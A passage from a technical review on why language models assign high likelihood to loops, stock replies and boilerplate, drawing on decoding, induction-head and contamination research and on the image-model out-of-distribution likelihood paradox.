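The team also built meaningless paragraphs by stringing together common four-token sequences at random, such as "in the middle of" and "the top of the". When they drew from the ten most common sequences, perplexity was 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs. Drawing from the top hundred gave 18.2, still lower than for real paragraphs. A check for one phrase repeated back to back could miss this text because it mixes different sequences at random.

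Similar nonsense did not get good scores on the measures that compare a translation or summary with a source or reference text. He and colleagues suspect that the random phrases fit those texts too poorly. However, a copy of the whole article scored higher than real summaries on one of these measures, the mean log-likelihood that BART assigns to a summary given the article (−0.37 against an average of −1.38). On the total log-likelihood, which usually favours short texts, the copy scored much lower than the real summaries (−166 against −83).

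Neither team had people rate the damaged texts, but readers would almost certainly prefer one copy of "hard to miss." to thirty.

### Newer models

Nearly all the numbers so far come from the translation systems and GPT-2, which are now outdated. Newer models write far better in normal use, but normal use rarely produces their most probable texts, so those texts may still be bad.

Evidence from newer models is less complete but supports the same conclusion. Yoon and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-1.7B provides the most direct evidence, although an AI model rather than people judged the repetitive replies.

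*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports people's ratings of 300 texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Human writing averaged 3.26, while beam search averaged 2.00, the lowest of any method. In one example, Llama 3.1 with a beam width of only three wrote a continuation in which an officer commands the 1st Battalion of a regiment one year, the 2nd the next, then the 3rd and the 4th. Each sentence is fluent, but the text keeps repeating the same event with a new battalion number.

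The same paper reports a correlation of just 0.097 between the ratings and a detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote the text. The detector measures how predictable a text is and how varied its wording is, and it can flag both loops and gibberish. It gave the battalion text a probability of 1.00 and a page of garbled half-words 0.88. The near-zero correlation therefore provides little evidence about whether readers like probable text, though it is easy to misread as a direct test of premise 4.

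Human writing is still less predictable to newer models than their own usual output. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 token choices with Qwen3-8B and found that standard sampling methods picked one of the model's top two tokens much more often than human writers did. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that, on average across five open models, about 18% of the tokens in human text were outside the model's ten most probable, though the typical human token still ranked first or second.

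These results describe how people write and are only indirect evidence of what they like to read. They also come from fairly small open models. Still, none of them gives reason to think that newer models have made premise 4 true.

### Why likelihood looks reliable in ordinary tests

Likelihood is a useful sign of quality over most of its range, which supports the case for a penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' data, ratings improved as likelihood rose from the level of gibberish to the turning point. Plain samples from GPT-2 were less probable than human text, so a modest push towards higher likelihood would have moved them in the right direction.

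Results in translation are similar. Beam search with a width of 10 beat greedy search by a full BLEU point, and when Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, even the most probable output was slightly better than beam search's. Without a fixed length, searching further makes translations worse. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows BLEU peaking at a width of 10 and then declining as translations become too short. This common decline is called the beam search curse. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) instead seeks to explain why narrow beams give good results.

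In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested whether likelihood can identify good answers. They classified answers above a likelihood threshold as good and those below it as bad, then measured how often this was right. Accuracy rose quickly as the threshold increased to a log-probability of −2.5, then levelled off, and fell once the threshold passed −1. It fell because a threshold that high rejects many correct answers, so the drop does not show that very probable answers are worse. But the plateau means that extra likelihood soon adds little information about quality, and the team chose to require a minimum probability instead of maximising it.

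A developer who tests a likelihood penalty on ordinary samples will mostly see the part of the curve where quality rises with likelihood, so the penalty will look sound. If 0.5% of samples lie beyond the turning point, as for the prompt in Zhang and colleagues' histogram, a test on 200 samples would contain about one such text, and more than a third of these tests would contain none.

If the developer instead picks the most likely of the same 200 samples, the rare texts are often chosen, as in the earlier best-of-N example. The chosen text is past the turning point about 63% of the time. A text just past that point may still be good, since ratings there are near their peak. Loops have a much higher likelihood, and plain sampling almost never produces them, but a model trained to raise the likelihood of its own text can, as Qwen3-1.7B did.

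## Why language models find repetitive and generic text so probable

Repetitive and generic text becomes probable in several ways. A loop is probable mostly because the text already contains copies of it, while a stock reply is probable from the first word because people use it in many contexts. Better models should solve this problem for likelihood penalties if such texts are probable only because models are imperfect, but they will still assign high probability to texts that are probable in the training data itself.

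### Each repetition makes the next more probable

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then gave it one sentence repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. The model only scored text it was given, as the base model does in a likelihood penalty.

A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. For example, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. With further copies, the average probability rose almost steadily until it reached a ceiling. This happened with sentences from Wikipedia and books, and even with strings of randomly chosen tokens, including one that contained "backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine". The probability rose faster and further for sentences that were more probable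 to begin with. Greedy search picks probable tokens, so the sentences it writes are especially likely to be repeated. In one run, the model wrote that a lunar crater lay on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeated that sentence over and over.

This rise explains how a loop can reach such a high mean log-likelihood. The first copy may be no more probable than ordinary prose, but the tokens in later copies are much more probable and raise the mean.

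Xu and colleagues found the preference for repetition surprising, because only about 0.02% of sentences in their training text repeat the one before. They suspected that the model learns a shortcut, copying whatever followed the same words earlier, but they did not determine the deeper cause.

### How a model copies

Other researchers had already found a mechanism for such a shortcut. Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Two kinds of head can work together to copy. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes the steps, which are easy to follow on a text that contains "South Crater" and later reaches "South" again:

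1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to each position some information about the token before it. The position of "Crater" now also carries the information that "South" came before it.
2. When the text reaches the second "South", an induction head in a later layer looks for earlier positions that carry "South" as their previous token. It finds "Crater".
3. The induction head copies the token from that position, which raises the probability that "Crater" comes next.

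None of these steps depends on what the tokens mean, which fits the result with random strings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports that these two kinds of head are enough to produce copying in a small two-layer model. The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

Copying also helps a model predict text, because a name that has appeared once in an article will probably appear again. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that disabling induction heads removes most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that whether these heads develop depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens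 recur in the training text and how reliable those repetitions are.

Induction heads are probably not the whole explanation. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found no strong match between the layers containing neurons involved in repetition and those containing induction heads in Pythia and LLaMA, two families of open models. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) caused repetition by artificially activating a single internal feature.

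Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, offer evidence that copying sustains loops more than it starts them. They gave a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and had it continue each one by greedy search. About 82% of the continuations ended in a loop. They then gave the model a second set of prompts, each containing two copies of one of the repeated sequences, so that both sets led to the same loops.

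The model gave loops that followed ordinary text a high probability from the first cycle, and many heads each contributed a little. When the prompt already contained copies, the probability started much lower and rose sharply around the second cycle, and a few heads contributed most of it. Two of these heads also became active in the loops that followed ordinary text, but only after about two cycles. Something else probably starts those loops, and the copying heads contribute once the text contains copies.

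The theoretical paper *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) also offers an explanation. It argues that in a very long context, the next token comes to depend only on the current one, and that such a system can settle into a cycle. But this result describes a limit, and the steady rise that Xu and colleagues measured shows that the model relies heavily on earlier copies before any such limit.

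### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, have made loops a practical problem again. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) collects 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the next-token prediction fell towards zero as soon as a loop began. Sentences that repeated the same idea in different words often came before the loop. Attention concentrated on the most recent tokens and a few fixed positions, so once the recent text was repetitive, the model had little else to draw on.

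Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, suggest a reason why such a loop might start. Suppose a model can either take a useful next step or restate something it has already written. Restating is easy to learn. If the model cannot tell which of *n* possible steps is the useful one, training leads it to divide their probability evenly:

$$P(\text{restate}) = p \qquad P(\text{each possible step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

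In a toy experiment, a small transformer learned to walk through a maze with five paths leading from a junction. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and returned to the start with probability 0.3. At the junction, a network that cannot identify the right path gives each one 0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.14, which is less than 0.3. Greedy search therefore returns to the start every time, although the training walks usually moved forward. The trained network did loop this way and reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

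### Why stock replies beat specific ones

The way probability is divided among possible replies also favours stock replies. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) reported that chatbots of the time tended to give safe answers such as "I don't know" whatever the user had written. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that dull replies resemble one another more than diverse replies do.

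Suppose the message is "What are you doing tonight?" and 2% of people reply with exactly "I don't know." The other 98% name a plan, using 10,000 different wordings that are about equally common. Each wording then has a probability of about 0.0098%, so "I don't know" is about 200 times as probable as any one of them, even though nearly everyone names a plan.

The stock reply also has an advantage because it fits thousands of different messages. The model therefore gets thousands of examples of it and can predict it from very little information about the message. A specific reply such as "At my sister's play" is probable only after certain messages, and the model has to learn which ones. Where it has not, it spreads probability over many specific replies, as the network did with the paths in the maze.

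Li and colleagues proposed choosing replies by mutual information, which measures how much a message and a reply have to do with each other. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) sets out two versions. Leaving out a term for length, the simpler one picks the reply *y* that maximises

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$$

The second term lowers the score of replies that are probable regardless of the message. With λ = 1, if "I don't know" makes up 2% of replies to this message and 2% of replies in general, its score is zero. If "At my sister's play" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 as a reply to this message and 1 in 10 million in general, its score is about 6.9 nats. A plain likelihood penalty has only the first term, so it ranks "I don't know" higher.

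The other version adds a term for how well the reply predicts the message, which requires a second model trained in reverse. Li and colleagues reported more varied replies, higher BLEU scores and better human ratings. Neither formula fully measures quality. At λ = 1, gibberish also scores about zero on the simpler one, because it is equally improbable with or without the message. In practice, Li and colleagues used the formulas to choose among candidates that beam search had already found.

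### Boilerplate and other predictable wording

Boilerplate is fixed wording that recurs across many documents, such as a copyright notice or the text of a download page. Its opening may be fairly improbable, because a model cannot predict when a notice will appear, but after a few words the training data contains essentially one continuation. Suppose the first five tokens of a 60-token notice have a total log-probability of −15 nats and each of the other 55 tokens has a probability of 0.99. The notice then has a log-likelihood of about −15.6 nats, or −0.26 per token. Sixty tokens of ordinary prose, at −1.5 nats each, would have a log-likelihood of −90. The notice therefore receives a smaller penalty than the prose, whether the penalty uses the total or the mean log-likelihood.

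Mahaut and Franzon give a real example of such text. After a line advertising a free download of the film *Justice League Doom*, greedy search produced "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download" and repeated it. When the prompt contained copies of the *Mortal Kombat* line, the model kept repeating it even under plain sampling. That could hardly happen unless each next token had a probability close to 1. The same effect occurs with the memorised *Alice in Wonderland* excerpt, although that text is good.

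A text can also be highly predictable without being a fixed form. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, trained a small GPT-2 model to finish very short stories and searched for its most probable endings of a given length. For a story in which Sarah's father buys her a telescope, the most probable nine-token ending was "Sarah was happy with her new telescope", with a perplexity of about 2.6. For one in which a girl is told to choose a puppy from a farm full of beagles, it was "Kaylee picked a beagle puppy", with a perplexity of about 2.1. These endings are bland but not wrong, and the person who wrote the telescope story ended it with "Sarah loved her new telescope", which was also the model's most probable seven-token ending.

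### How a perfect model can have a degenerate mode

The main argument in the same paper is that a model's mode can be degenerate even if the model has learned its training data perfectly. It only takes a small amount of contamination, meaning unwanted text whose probability is concentrated on a few forms.

Suppose that one reply in 10,000 in the training data is a blank form that nobody filled in, always with identical wording. The other replies are good, run to 100 tokens, and have an average surprisal of 1.5 nats per token. A perfect model gives the form its true probability of 10⁻⁴. A typical good reply has a probability of

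$$e^{-100 \times 1.5} = e^{-150} \approx 7 \times 10^{-66}$$

The blank form is about 10⁶¹ times as probable as that reply. A user who samples from the model will still get a good reply 9,999 times out of 10,000, because there are so many good replies. A search for the most probable reply, however, would return the blank form.

Making the form rarer hardly helps. Yoshida and colleagues worked out the threshold for a simple case in which *N* good texts are equally common, *M* bad texts are equally common, and the bad ones make up a share ε of the data. A bad text is the mode when

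$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N} \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \varepsilon > \frac{1}{1 + N/M}$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, the contamination has to exceed one third before a bad output is more probable than any single good one. For a scientific abstract that people could write in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, it only has to exceed 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. No realistic amount of data cleaning could reduce contamination below that level.

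The form has a total log-likelihood of −9.2 nats, compared with −150 for the good reply. If the penalty uses the total with a weight of 0.01, the form starts about 1.4 points of reward ahead. If the penalty uses the mean per token, the result depends on the form's length, and the form scores higher than the good reply only if it is longer than about six tokens. A 20-token form would have a mean of −0.46, compared with −1.5 for the good reply, while an empty reply, which contains only the end marker, would score far lower at −9.2.

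Yoshida and colleagues tested the argument by adapting the exact search method that had found so many empty translations. They ran it on LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it that other teams had trained to follow instructions. They gave each model 1,000 instructions.

| Model | Average probability of an empty reply | Instructions for which the empty reply is the mode |
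|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 16% |
| Guanaco | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.7% |

LLaMA's empty replies are about as rare as the blank form in the example, but they are the mode for most instructions. For Guanaco, the average probability of an empty reply is only one in 400,000, yet the empty reply is still the mode for 7.7% of instructions. Consistent with the argument, most of the instructions for which LLaMA's mode is not empty ask for a single fact, so the correct answer has few competing wordings. Instructions with longer human answers have empty modes more often, although the probability of an empty reply stays about the same.

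The searches also found that for 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was `<nooutput>`, presumably a placeholder from its training data. LLaMA's mode was often a copy of the prompt.

In the translation and story models, the most probable text of a given length was usually good. All 30 story endings in a random sample were grammatical and relevant. This supports the idea that the most probable text would be good if a small amount of bad text were excluded. However, the search only covered text of up to 12 tokens, which leaves little room for a repetitive loop.

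A likelihood penalty would help with some other kinds of contamination, such as scattered spelling mistakes. Yoshida and colleagues also imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. Nearly every sample from a perfect model would contain mistakes, but its mode would have none, because there are many ways to misspell a word and only one way to spell it correctly.

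The contamination argument also applies to loops. Pipis and colleagues added faulty examples to their maze data, making up 0.1% of the total. These examples only went back and forth between the start and the junction. Without them, the network's probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant as a loop continued, but with them it rose towards 1.

A perfect learner would behave the same way. In an ordinary training walk, one trip to the junction and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so eight in a row have a probability of about 4 in a million. Only 1 in 1,000 walks is faulty, but a faulty walk always produces eight in a row. After eight trips, the odds are therefore more than 250 to 1 that the walk is faulty and will keep looping. Similarly, if a few web pages repeat one line hundreds of times, a model is right to assign a high probability to a ninth copy of a line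 after eight in a row.

### Model error or a property of the data

If model error is the cause, repetitive and generic text should become less probable as models match their training data more closely. If the data is the cause, the probability should level off at the text's true rate in the data, so larger models should help only up to a point and cleaner data should help more. Open-ended prompts should remain the worst affected.

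Two studies provide direct evidence of model error. The small story model gave empty endings a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000, even though the stories it was trained on were clean. Yoshida and colleagues concede that this was definitely an error, probably a leftover from GPT-2's original training. Pipis and colleagues compared reasoning models with the larger models whose output they had learned from. On competition mathematics problems with greedy search, one small model looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher looped in 4%. A student that had copied its teacher perfectly would not loop so much more often. Among models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, looping fell from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion.

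Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, shows that training data alone does not determine how often a model falls into repetition. The test started from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token, giving the model only the last two tokens each time. Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token forever from 43% of the starting pairs. GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of text, did so from 5%. The test is far removed from normal writing, and nine tokens of added context can change the result.

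Part of the evidence that models learn repetition from their training data comes from experiments by Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) in *Repetition In Repetition Out*. They sorted the text in each of five training collections by how repetitive it was, divided it into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different sets of instructions and measured the share of two-token sequences in its output that were repeats. The share was 48% before fine-tuning, 15% after training on a set with little repetition, and 54% after training on a set with nearly twice as much repetition.

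Li and colleagues also report that models amplify the repetition in their data more than tenfold. This doesn't prove model error, because the study used greedy search, which can amplify repetition even when the model is perfect. Greedy search produces only heads for the coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

Findings on whether larger models repeat themselves less are mixed. In Li and colleagues' tests of OPT, a family of open models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and there was still a good deal of it at 66 billion. Mahaut and Franzon found loops after 98.9% of prompts in the smallest of three Pythia models, and after 82.5% and 83.1% in the two larger ones. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping, although in one model family the looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. In another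 family it stayed close to 30%. Two leading closed models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, looped on only 5% to 7% of the same problems.

Both explanations seem right, but for different kinds of text. Model error explains much of how loops start, especially in small reasoning models, and better training should reduce it. The data explanation is hard to reject for empty or fixed-form replies to open-ended prompts, because a reply that is very rare in the data can still be more probable than any other single reply. Once a loop is under way, copying is often the correct prediction, so a better model would still give it high probability.

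Most of these studies count loops in text that models write themselves, but a likelihood penalty depends on the probability the base model assigns to a loop written by the model being trained. Mahaut and Franzon's results give little reason to expect larger base models to assign such loops lower probability, since the probability of continuing a loop rose more sharply from cycle to cycle in the larger Pythia models. The evidence is thin because the largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters and ran at reduced precision. Still, a larger base model could well loop less in its own writing and assign a very high probability to another model's loop.

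## High likelihood for unfamiliar data in image models, and whether it carries over to text

The second premise of the argument for a likelihood penalty is that unfamiliar text has a low likelihood under the base model. Much of the research on this idea uses images. An image classifier can go badly wrong on images unlike those it was trained on. An old proposal, usually credited to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, is to train a second model on the same images to estimate how probable an image is, and to reject any image with a low estimate. This works only if unfamiliar images get low likelihoods, but some get much higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

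### House numbers and photographs

For *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained three types of model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood each model assigned to pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. Glow is a flow, which turns random noise into an image through a series of reversible steps. PixelCNN predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts text one token at a time. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, builds an image from a compact code and gives only an approximate likelihood. All three assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images.

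The table shows Glow's results on this pair and on a pair of greyscale collections, in bits per dimension. This is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

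A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap in the first row is about 3,300 bits per image. The house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout the distribution, so a few outliers do not explain the gap. It was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed it. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. They are probably the closest visual equivalent of looping text.

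When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it gave photographs lower likelihoods, as premise 2 predicts. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found the same asymmetry in a flow and in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They measured detection with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher likelihood than a random unfamiliar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For models trained on photographs and tested on house numbers, AUROC was 0.063 for the flow and 0.064 for the diffusion model. With the collections swapped, it was 0.987 and 0.996.

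Likelihood therefore fails to detect unfamiliar images mainly when they are simpler than the familiar ones. It separates random noise from photographs perfectly, and a likelihood penalty is similarly good at detecting gibberish in text.

### Variance, complexity and entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the house numbers' higher likelihood to variance. The two collections have roughly the same average image, but pixel values vary less in the house numbers. Log-likelihood curves downwards near a peak, so images closer to the average score higher. For a simplified version of Glow, the team derived an approximate formula that predicts higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever the model's parameters. The explanation also predicts that moving an image's colours towards grey should raise its likelihood, and this happened in both collections.

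Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that this explanation treats each pixel separately. A ball in the hole of a doughnut has the same centre and a smaller spread in every direction, yet the two shapes do not overlap. They fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to CIFAR-10, including the correlations between pixels. It gave photographs an average log-likelihood of about 5,060 and house numbers about −199,300, and separated the two perfectly. A different type of flow did too. The variance of the data was the same in all these tests, so low variance alone cannot cause the problem, which also depends on the model.

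A broader version of the idea replaces variance with complexity. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood across 12 image datasets was below −0.9. In a more controlled test, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until the whole image was one colour, and likelihood rose at each step. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects diffusion models too.

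Serrà and colleagues proposed a correction that subtracts the compressed size *L*, in bits per dimension, from the model's negative log-likelihood in the same unit:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A higher score means a less familiar image. In an invented example, a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.2 when compressed, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.3. The photograph scores −0.7 and the house number 0.1, so the corrected score correctly marks the house number as less familiar, even though it has the higher likelihood. The compressor acts as a general-purpose model of images, which makes the score a likelihood ratio. With Glow, the correction raised AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950.

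The complexity correction did worse in other tests. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), the plain likelihood from a VAE trained on clothing perfectly distinguished both noise and pictures of scenes from clothing, but the corrected score did no better than guessing on either. Kamkari and colleagues found that the correction also made detection worse when the familiar data was simple. For a flow trained on house numbers and tested on photographs, it lowered AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771. Correcting for complexity may therefore worsen detection in some cases that likelihood already handled well.

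Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a mathematical reason for expecting simple data to score well. Let *Q* be the source of the unfamiliar data and *p* the model. Then the average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[\log p(y)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - H(Q)$$

A detector needs the KL divergence, which measures how much *Q* differs from the model. The entropy *H(Q)* depends only on the unfamiliar data. If it is low enough, the unfamiliar data can have a higher average likelihood than the familiar data even when the divergence is large.

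Suppose a perfect model of the earlier coin, which has a 0.6 chance of heads, scores tosses of another coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The second coin has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss and a divergence from the model of 0.326 bits, for a total surprisal of 0.795 bits. The familiar coin has no divergence from the model, but its entropy is 0.971 bits. Over 100 tosses, the unfamiliar coin's sequences average about 80 bits of surprisal and the familiar coin's about 97, so the model typically assigns higher probability to the unfamiliar sequences even though it models the familiar coin perfectly.

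Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure how much entropy contributes in real image models, which is hard to do in so many dimensions. They also concede that model errors may be part of the problem. If photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers zero likelihood, however low their entropy.

### The typical set and a test based on it

A related explanation, suggested by Nalisnick and colleagues in their paper on typicality, is that house numbers have a high density under a model of photographs but lie outside its typical set. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability if it is small enough. This would explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 do not generate house numbers despite assigning them a high density.

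They applied the two-sided test described earlier to the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of images. To set the margin, they drew many batches from familiar images kept out of training and chose a value that would accept about 99% of those batches.

With Glow trained on photographs, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of batches of photographs. A reward has to score one reply at a time, so the results for large batches are of limited help, although scoring a long reply does average over many tokens.

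The test fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only about 1% of batches of 25 letter images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that this can happen because the test accounts for the entropy of the familiar data but not of the incoming data, so a large divergence and a low entropy can add up to a total that is normal for familiar data.

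Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt that the typical set explains the problem. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set leaves out the sequence of all heads. Replacing one member of the set with that sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so being small and probable cannot make the typical set the right boundary. They also doubt that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs would produce images of house numbers, even with unlimited samples.

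The first objection is weaker for text because there is separate evidence that people dislike highly probable text, so the case against loops does not depend on where the typical set ends. Zhang and colleagues also accept that a typicality test can be useful. If a model wrongly gives some unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than any training image, a test for unusually high values will detect them, whatever the cause.

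### Errors that ordinary testing misses

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to estimation error, meaning that the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. In their example, there are a million familiar items, all equally probable, and 100 unfamiliar items with a true probability of zero. A model mistakenly moves a share ε of its probability to the unfamiliar items and divides it evenly among them. Each unfamiliar item becomes more probable than any familiar one once ε exceeds about one in 10,000. Yoshida and colleagues' argument uses the same inequality, but there the misplaced probability comes from contaminated training data. At an error of one in 10,000, the average log-likelihood of familiar items falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. A developer who tests the model on familiar data, or looks at a few samples from it, is unlikely to notice the error.

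Several experiments suggest that the model is part of the cause. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels that are not specific to the training images. A picture of a house number can get a high likelihood because its neighbouring pixels tend to match, as they do in most pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, to give particular unfamiliar images lower likelihoods, and it did so while keeping the likelihood of familiar images high. Models of this kind can therefore represent a better solution, but ordinary training does not seem to find it.

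A model's distribution can also have the wrong shape for its data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives the example of a single bell curve that peaks at zero, a value highly unusual in the data. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) trained flows on points in two separate clusters. A flow that started from one bell-shaped cloud gave points between the clusters an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of the training data. A flow that started from two clouds gave the points between the clusters an average of −40.11.

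Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the difference between the typical set and the region of high density. They argue that, because their own test succeeds, the failure of plain likelihood to detect outliers need not mean the model is badly calibrated.

Larger models are not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar data. In Just and Ghosal's tests, a flow with 1.1 million parameters separated images of clothing from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.918. A version with 34.6 million parameters fitted the clothing much better, but its AUROC was only 0.735.

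### Thin regions and arbitrary coordinates

Kamkari and colleagues use local intrinsic dimension to explain how a region of images can have high density but little probability. This dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can change while staying in the same dense region. Simple images have fewer such directions.

Suppose familiar images fill a sheet 1 unit long, 1 unit wide and 0.001 units thick, and unfamiliar ones fill a thread 1 unit long, 0.001 units wide and 0.001 units thick. The sheet has 1,000 times the volume of the thread. If the model puts 0.2% of its probability on the thread and the rest on the sheet, the probability density is about twice as high on the thread. Each additional dimension in which only the unfamiliar images were this thin would multiply that density ratio by another 1,000, and real images have thousands of dimensions.

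Their detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its estimated local dimension are high. For the flow trained on photographs, requiring both raised AUROC for house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936, without reducing the 0.987 for the reverse pairing. Celebrity faces remained difficult to detect, with an AUROC of 0.655.

Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the cause, partly because flows can give their own samples lower likelihoods than unfamiliar images. But the flawed model in Zhang and colleagues' example does this too. Nearly all its samples are familiar items, and each has a lower probability than any unfamiliar item. Kamkari and colleagues also accept that a good model can be wrong in a region of tiny volume. The two explanations seem compatible, since geometry can explain why a very small error has a large effect on density.

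Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a different problem, which would remain even if a model learned the density perfectly. Density depends on how the data is recorded. Suppose a pixel's brightness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere. If a camera records the square of the brightness instead, a pixel with brightness 0.1 has a density of 5 and one with brightness 0.9 has a density of about 0.56. The pixels are the same, but the dark one now looks much more normal. Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable change of coordinates can give every point almost any density. They conclude that density cannot identify anomalies without further assumptions about how the data should be recorded.

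### Which explanations apply to text

Text consists of separate tokens, so a language model gives each text a probability instead of a density. That rules out the coordinate problem in its original form, but unfamiliar text could still receive high likelihood. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues used has a basic setup close to that of a language model, because it generates pixel values one after another from a fixed list. It still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs.

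| Explanation for images | Counterpart in text |
|---|---|
| Low variance of pixels | None, since tokens have no average or distance from it |
| Low complexity | Loops and boilerplate, which compress well |
| Low entropy of the source | The same formula, which covers discrete data |
| Typical set | The same idea, with a reference level for each prompt |
| Estimation error | Misplaced probability shared by a few texts |
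| Choice of coordinates | A weaker dependence on how text is divided into tokens |
| Low intrinsic dimension | A small number of possible wordings |

The evidence on complexity carries over to text particularly well. Averaging noise over larger blocks resembles adding copies of a phrase to a Wikipedia passage, which lowered perplexity in the experiments described earlier. Kirichenko and colleagues' result also has a parallel in text, where strings of common four-token sequences had lower perplexity than real paragraphs, although the strings made no sense as a whole.

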